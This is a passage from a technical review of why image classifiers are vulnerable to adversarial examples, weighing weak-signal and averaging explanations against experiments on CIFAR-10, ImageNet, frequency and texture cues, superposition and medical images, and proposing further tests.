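| Do attacks transfer between networks? | yes, all networks learn the same weak signal | yes, all networks learn the same sum |
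| Does perturbation learning work with a fixed label shift? | yes, if the weak signal outgrows the strong one | yes, if the perturbation is long enough |
| What does deleting weak signals do? | standard training becomes robust | networks stay fragile |
| What do finer labels do? | little | networks become more robust |

The averaging entry for perturbation learning follows from a short calculation. Suppose each class has 50 clusters with centres of length 100, and we push each training example towards the other class by a perturbation of length $L$ along the signed sum of the centres. This changes the example's component along every centre direction by $L/10$. We then swap the labels and train a new network that also averages. Its units for the positive label add up examples from the negative clusters, so they have a component of $5L$ along each positive centre direction and $100-5L$ along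 each negative one. With $L=14$ these components are 70 and 30, and the new network classifies clean examples correctly. It does so once $L$ exceeds 10, which is also the length at which an attack fools the original averaging network.

Deleting signals is a less clear-cut test than the table suggests. One could subtract from every cluster example its component along the signed sum of the centres, which is only a tenth of the example's length. The signed centres would then add up to zero, so no linear classifier could separate the classes and the averaged network would give ties. Neither theory covers the network that training would find on the modified data. If cleaning a real data set makes networks more robust, it may have removed either kind of fragile feature.

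### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without class features. He trained a ResNet18 $f$ on CIFAR-10, then ten more networks $f_i$ of the same kind from fresh random weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of $f$ for the target class. His attack lowers

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb E_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big],$$

so it has to fool $f$ while the other ten networks keep giving the correct label $y$. The radius was 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2.5 for $\ell_2$ attacks. He then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with these examples. The last two columns give the new network's accuracy on test images with their correct labels and with shifted labels.

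| Attack | Fools $f$ (%) | Fools a newly trained network (%) | Correct labels (%) | Shifted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new attack works almost as well on $f$ but hardly ever transfers, and a new network trained on its examples can learn only to match the visible content with the wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that standard attacks find some adversarial examples that come from features, not that all adversarial examples do. They also said the result supported the link between transfer and learnable features, since both disappeared together.

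Neither the patch theorem nor the cluster theorem describes such examples. Each proves that one perturbation fools every trained network, but there could be others that fool only one. In the patch model, these could come from the random starting weights. A filter keeps some of them, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack on those can be strong. Starting weights differ between networks, so the attack would neither transfer nor contain information about the classes. Nakkiran did not test why his examples fool the network.

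He also gave a toy example that neither account explains. Every image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost every test image. These data have no weak signal, and with one strong signal per class there is nothing to average. The fragility comes from fitting wrong labels, much as in Hao and Zhang's linear model.

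### How much robust signal leaks into the mislabelled images

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the leakage in the random-target version of perturbation learning with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the average product of feature and label is zero. The attack moves the feature towards the label and raises the average to 0.1, so a new network can learn a robust feature from the perturbations. If every label is wrong, the average only rises from −1 to −0.9, and the feature still points to the wrong class.

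In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He used the ten weight vectors of a robust linear classifier as features. Because these features are linear, he could verify exactly that they are robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on these ten features alone, using the mislabelled images, and tested it on clean images. Its accuracy was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with the fixed shift, compared with 10% for guessing.

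Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%. That total matches the accuracy Ilyas and colleagues reported on Restricted ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than his comparison implies. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since non-linear robust features could leak more. He found no leakage with the fixed shift and concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result.

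This rules out robust linear class features as the source of the fixed-shift accuracy, but it doesn't rule out averaging, because a sum of many strong signals is fragile and would fail Goh's robustness check.

### Sorting adversarial examples by kind

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of example. It trains four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different random weights, and averages their outputs into $\tilde f$. For an original image $x$ of class $y$ and its adversarial version $x'$ with target class $y'$, it computes

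$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities and $\rho_{y,y'}$ is its average over pairs of clean images from the two classes. A value of 1 means that the attack changed the image, for the other networks, as much as swapping it for a real image of the target class. A value near 0 means that only the attacked network reacted, which marks the example as an adversarial bug.

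Bugs are also less stable. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, while 86% of examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to their original class.

The table gives results, in per cent, for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. "Robust" is accuracy under a 100-step targeted PGD attack, and "bugs" is the share of successful attacks with $JS_\Delta<0.1$. A dash marks a value the paper does not report.

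| Radius | Standard training: robust | bugs | Adversarial training: robust | bugs | Standard training on "robust" images: robust | bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | 83.2 | – | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 78.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | – | 14.2 | 24.5 | 1.7 | – |

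For the standard network, bugs make up most of the successful attacks that PGD finds at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. Bugs still exist at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of images at that radius (on a smaller network).

The two kinds respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against small changes to the weights instead of the input, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. With this method, the average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation needed to alter features that the networks share stayed at about 3/255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13/255.

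$JS_\Delta$ does not distinguish weak signals from averaged strong ones. The paper describes a high value as the use of non-robust features, but a sum of strong signals that all five networks had learned would produce an equally high value.

### Training on "robust" images

The robust images come from Ilyas and colleagues' procedure for keeping only the features an adversarially trained network uses. The procedure changes one training image until the network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a second image, then gives the changed image the second image's label.

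*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that robust accuracy at radius 8/255 falls from 61.6% for a network trained adversarially on the original CIFAR-10 images to 2.0% for one given standard training on the robust images. This comparison changes both the images and the training method. With standard training on both sets of images, switching from the original images to the robust ones raises robust accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.0% at 8/255, but from 3.7% to 42.2% at 3/255.

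Engstrom and colleagues use the robust images as a counterexample to any claim that some part of standard training makes networks fragile on every data set. Given the new numbers, that argument holds only at small radii.

Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, so bugs do not explain the shortfall. The paper also reports another set of images, generated from the features of the network trained on robust images, which resembled those generated from a standard network. It concludes that standard training again produced non-robust features from images meant to contain none, because features depend on how a network processes an image as well as on the data.

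Averaging predicts this, since the strong signals are still in the images and standard training can combine them. The weak-signal account can explain it only if the procedure left weak signals in the images. It may have done so. The adversarially trained network that supplied the features fails on 38% of test images under attacks of size 8/255, so it must rely on some features that such attacks can reverse.

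The gain in robustness from finer labels is more direct evidence for averaging. Besides running their own experiments, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling the parts of objects improved robustness.

### Features that share directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes another explanation that doesn't require a weak signal. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. The effects of small changes to many overlapping features then add up, as they do in an averaged network.

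Gorton and Lewis trained a toy network to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They controlled how much the features overlapped in the hidden units by changing how often each feature was zero. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with the overlap, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the overlap.

Superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, so more hidden units should make a network less fragile, whereas the averaging result of Frei and colleagues holds at any width. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in a real ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features each. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, and they know of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But if adversarial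 training removes weak signals, the network has fewer features to represent, which should also improve reconstruction.

### An experiment with both causes

One data set can contain both several strong signals per class and a weak signal. Suppose each input has 16 patches. One contains a strong signal of length 10, drawn from $K$ possible ones for its class. The other fifteen contain either a weak class signal of length 1 or only noise. A two-layer ReLU network with shared filters learns to separate two classes. The attacker can move each patch by up to $\epsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm, but only along signals of the kind that belongs in that patch. This rules out writing strong signals into weak patches, the attack that defeated the hand-built robust filters. Under this restriction, some classifier is robust up to $\epsilon\approx7.1$.

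If training averages as in the cluster proof, each filter contains $10/K$ of every strong signal of its class and 15 of the weak one. Ignoring noise, the network fails at

$$\epsilon=\frac{100/K+n^2}{\sqrt2\,\big(10/\sqrt K+n^2\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of patches with a weak signal.

| Strong signals per class | No weak signal | Weak signal in 15 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
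| 10 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Either cause alone makes the network fragile. When both are present, deleting the weak signal triples the radius but leaves it far below 7.1. The network would then withstand an attack of size 1.5 and fail at 3, which resembles the CIFAR-10 results on robust images at 3/255 and 8/255. Labels that identify the strong signal should help a lot once the weak signal is deleted, but much less before then, because the weak signal still separates the two classes. A cubic activation would be a useful control because it gives the strong signals a sum of $1000/K$ against 15, which should mostly remove both kinds of fragility.

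If a simulation confirmed these numbers, the same two changes could be tried on photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes arranged in 20 groups, so one could build its robust version and give networks standard training on the original or robust images, with either the 20 group labels or all 100 class labels. If the finer labels raised robust accuracy on the group task much more for the robust images than for the originals, averaging would be the likely cause of the fragility that remains after cleaning. If the finer labels made no difference, leftover weak signals would be the more likely cause.

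## Whether the synthetic non-robust patches match anything in real images

The weak-signal account applies to photographs only if they contain something like the non-robust patches. Li and Li assume that the non-robust signal is weak, fills most patches, is shared by every example of a class, and is separate from the robust signal. They suggest texture, such as a cat's fur, as a possible match.

### Robust and non-robust versions of a photograph

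In the patch data, one can replace every robust vector with zeros and check whether the network still names the class. Li and Li call the share of correct answers the feature learning accuracy,

$$\mathbb P_{(X_f,\,y)}\big[\arg\max_i F_i(X_f)=y\big],$$

where $X_f$ is an input that keeps only one type of feature.

Photographs have no known vectors to delete, so Li and Li adapted Ilyas and colleagues' procedure for making robust images. With $G(X)$ for a reference network's last hidden layer on image $X$, they solved

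$$\min_{\hat X}\;\|G(\hat X)-G(X)\|_2 .$$

$\hat X$ is the non-robust version of $X$ if the reference network had standard training, and the robust version if it had adversarial training. Both versions keep the label of $X$.

Li and Li then trained networks with both methods and tracked their accuracy on both sets of images. They used a ResNet18 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 for MNIST, and a WideResNet-34-10 with a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives the final accuracies in per cent.

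| Data set | Training | Clean test | Robust test | Non-robust versions | Robust versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 99.6 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 99.4 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 86.3 | 45.1 | 10.9 | 67.9 |
| SVHN | standard | 96.8 | 0.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 92.0 | 58.6 | 35.5 | 77.0 |

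Accuracy on all three data sets changes in the direction the theorems predict, but the sizes fit less well. On SVHN, the standard network did almost as well on the robust versions as on the non-robust ones. In the simulated patch data, a standard network's filters contain so little of the robust feature that noise would decide its answer on robust-only inputs, and its accuracy would be close to chance, which is one half for two classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust versions by 81 points but raised accuracy on the robust versions by only 7.

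### The risk of circularity

The two sets of images are named after the training method of the reference network, and no step in the procedure tests whether a small perturbation can erase what an image contains. Suppose the two methods produced networks that differed in some way unrelated to fragility, such as their use of colour. Images matched to either type of network would still suit other networks of that type best, so the table would look much the same.

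The images may also contain a mixture of robust and weak signals. Adversarially trained MNIST networks classify 39% of the non-robust versions correctly, well above chance, so those images contain something that these networks use. Standard networks classify 61% of the robust versions of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which could mean that the networks learned robust signals or that the robust versions still contain weak ones.

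The starting point of the search also matters, but Li and Li do not state it for the three data sets. Their illustrations start from random noise. If the search began from another photograph, as in Ilyas and colleagues' version, a tiny change would be enough to match a standard network's response. The result would still look like the starting photograph, and a robust network would label it by its visible content. The robust network's accuracy would then be close to 10%, which is what the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored.

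### Attacks that copy another image's features

A second experiment by Li and Li comes closer to testing whether the signal is weak. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255 so that a reference network's last hidden layer responded to each one as it would to a random image of a target class. They did this once with a standard reference network and once with an adversarially trained one, then tested the perturbed images on separately trained networks. The table gives the percentage of images that the tested network assigned to the target class, averaged over five runs.

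| Tested network | Reference network | Dog → cat | Car → plane | Plane → car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | standard | 80.4 | 54.1 | 76.7 |
| Standard | adversarially trained | 9.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Adversarially trained | standard | 15.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained | adversarially trained | 26.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

(The paper's text gives different numbers for the second row, which its table lists under the third.)

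The first row shows that a change of 8/255 is enough to rewrite features that two separately trained standard networks share. The second row is weaker evidence that standard networks ignore robust features. Adversarial training has taught the reference network to respond little to changes of this size, so the attack can barely alter its features. A standard network could therefore rely partly on robust features and still withstand the attack.

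### Looking by frequency

Other groups have looked for fragile signals without using a trained network to define them. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness or colour across many pixels, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A class signal at high frequencies would therefore be weak, extend across the whole picture and look like noise.

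ImageNet contains such a signal. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on severely filtered photographs. With only high frequencies, accuracy could exceed 50%, although the remaining detail is almost invisible until the pixel values are rescaled. With only low frequencies, the pictures looked like globs of colour, but accuracy still exceeded 30%. A ResNet-50 reached 76% on unfiltered images.

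Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) found much less on CIFAR-10 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split the frequencies at a distance $r$ from the lowest one, trained a ResNet18 on only one part and tested it on the original images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| $r$ | Trained on frequencies up to $r$ | Trained on frequencies above $r$ |
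|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

All eight networks fitted more than 93% of their training images. The frequencies up to $r=4$ are fewer than 5% of the total, yet they contain most of the information needed for classification. The low numbers in the last column do not prove that high frequencies lack class information, because the test images had smooth areas of colour that were absent from the training images. Yin and colleagues filtered their training and test images in the same way.

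The order in which networks learn features fits the patch model poorly. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a network learned low frequencies first and high ones later. If high frequencies were the non-robust feature, the theorem on standard training would predict the reverse. Tsilivis and Kempe found a similar order in kernel features, with robust features first.

Adversarial training shifts networks' sensitivity towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues added single waves to test images and found that a standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with speckle noise from 70% to 82%, but lowered it on images with artificial fog, a low-frequency change, from 90% to 73%. PGD perturbations of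 the standard network spread evenly over all frequencies, while those of the adversarially trained network concentrated at low ones.

The pattern changes with the data set. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies of a perturbation affect a network's output most. For standard CIFAR-10 networks these were high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version), they were low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. The result held for another architecture, resized images and $\ell_2$ attacks.

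Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted frequencies. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made almost no difference on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. So although high frequencies can support an ImageNet classifier, as Yin and colleagues found, a network given the whole image hardly needs them. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations also depend on the network, since those of standard and robust networks trained on the same data differ in frequency.

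The fragile signals tend to look like noise. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) compared AlexNet and ResNet50 networks after standard and adversarial training. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what appears to be unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour or shading around edges.

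### Looking by texture

The best-known evidence on texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, 2018), which tests networks on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. People mostly classify such images by shape. The same architecture also learned to use shape when its training images were redrawn with unrelated textures.

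Adversarial training appears to have a similar effect. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and better capture long-range structure such as shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also describes these networks as more shape-biased, but reports that their hidden units detect low-level features and do not specialise in shape or texture.

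In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that tests with conflicting cues measure which cue a network prefers, not how much it relies on each. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy networks and people lost. Standard convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance. Medical networks relied more on colour, and remote-sensing networks relied more on texture.

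Even if networks did rely on texture, texture would not be a non-robust feature in the sense of the proofs. Elephant skin is plainly visible, and replacing it changes an image by far more than 8/255 per pixel. The cue-conflict test measures which of two strong signals a network relies on more. Texture fits the proofs' assumption that the signal covers many patches, but their assumption that the signal is weak needs separate evidence.

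### Medical images

The fragile signal also appears in medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied perturbation learning to five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and retinal scans, using perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and random target classes. Networks trained only on the mislabelled images reached 59% accuracy on original tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

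The study also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on the original test images and on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and contrast changes.

| Images | Test | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | original | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| Tissue slides | corrupted | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | original | 82.9 | 72.6 |
| Retinal scans | corrupted | 27.7 | 60.9 |

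Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images of the five sets by 2 to 12 points. This suggests that the fragile signal adds information that the robust one lacks, because switching between two equivalent signals would not lower accuracy. The drop could also come from the difficulty of adversarial training itself.

### Planted weak features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) planted weak and strong features in artificial data to explain why adversarial training reduced superposition, the overlap between features, in Gorton and Lewis's toy network. Elimadi used the same kind of network, which reconstructs 100 features from 20 hidden units. The 30 strong features had sizes up to 6, and the 70 weak ones had sizes up to 0.2. Each feature was usually zero, and in the sparsest setting it was active in one input in ten.

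In all four settings, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy weak features. In the two sparsest settings, the standard network kept all one hundred features. A network that keeps fewer features needs to overlap them less, which would explain Gorton and Lewis's result.

The construction makes the network likely to drop the weak features. In the sparsest setting, an attack is about 0.9 long, nearly five times the size of an active weak feature and a sixth the size of a strong one. The seventy weak features also account for only about 0.3% of the total squared signal, so the network loses almost nothing by dropping them. Elimadi notes that the results can be sensitive to the ratio of the two sizes.

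Elimadi follows Li and Li in making the weak features more numerous than the strong ones, but they are still not dense enough for the growth rule. A typical input has about seven active weak features and three active strong ones, but after cubing, the weak features sum to about 0.05 and the strong ones to about 560. The standard network kept the weak features because its task was to reproduce every input, whereas a classifier can ignore features its task does not require. The experiment shows how adversarial training could remove weak features, but not whether photographs contain them.

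### Judging the assumptions one at a time

The assumption that the non-robust signal is weak is the best supported of the four. Perturbation learning works at small radii in photographs and medical images, and Li and Li's feature attacks succeed within 8/255. These results show that a fragile signal exists, but not that it is weak in every patch, because a sum of strong signals over many patches can also change under a small perturbation.

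There is also good evidence that all examples of a class share the signal. A network trained on high frequencies alone can correctly classify half of new ImageNet photographs among a thousand classes, which it could not do by using the noise of its training images. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites work in which high frequencies dominate universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images. This is close to the patch theorem, where one recipe works for a whole class. But the theorem gives each class a single vector, while the real signal could consist of many patterns, each common to some of the images.

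Non-robust signals in real images seem unlikely to be independent of robust ones, especially on ImageNet. The patch model puts the two signals in different patches and makes them orthogonal. In a photograph, the sharp outline of an ear contributes to both low and high frequencies, so a filter that detects the outline picks up both. Maiya and colleagues found that ImageNet networks are most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies, where deletion also hurts accuracy most. When they concentrated the training attack on low frequencies, robust accuracy on ImageNet mostly rose and clean accuracy fell. An attack at those frequencies can hardly remove the weak, non-robust signal without affecting the strong, robust one. CIFAR-10 is closer to the model, since standard networks are vulnerable mainly at high frequencies and most of the useful class information is at low ones.

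None of these experiments tests density, meaning how many patches carry a signal. Frequency results can't show it because a wave covers every patch by definition. The texture experiments change whole images, and Li and Li's feature accuracies do not depend on where in the image a feature lies.

### How to measure density on photographs

A CIFAR-10 image divides into 16 patches of $8\times8$ pixels, the same number of patches as in Li and Li's simulation. One could train a classifier that scores each patch separately and adds the scores, then find the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that removes each patch's evidence for the correct class. In the patch model, erasing a signal of strength $\beta$ takes a perturbation of size $\beta$, so the size of that perturbation estimates the strength of the patch's signal. Patches that require more than 8/255 would count as strong and the rest as weak.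 One could then raise each estimated strength to the power $q$ and compare the sums for the two groups.

Suppose one patch withstands changes up to 40/255 and each of the other fifteen up to 5/255. The weak patches outnumber the strong one 15 to 1, but with $q=3$ their sum is $15\times5^3=1{,}875$, compared with $40^3=64{,}000$ for the strong patch, so the density condition fails. It would hold only if the strong patch withstood less than about 12/255.

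A classifier given standard training might underestimate the strong signals because it ignores them. One would then need to measure the strong patches with an adversarially trained classifier, which brings back some of the circularity. A second experiment needs only a ranking of the patches from weak to strong. One would blank out a growing share of the weak patches in the training images, give a new network standard training on them, and measure its robust accuracy on test images with the same share blanked out. If density causes the fragility, robust accuracy should stay near zero until the weak sum falls below the strong one, then rise sharply. If the network averages strong signals instead, blanking out weak patches should change little. As a control, one would blank out the same number of patches at random, because removing any part of an image may make it easier or harder to classify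 robustly.
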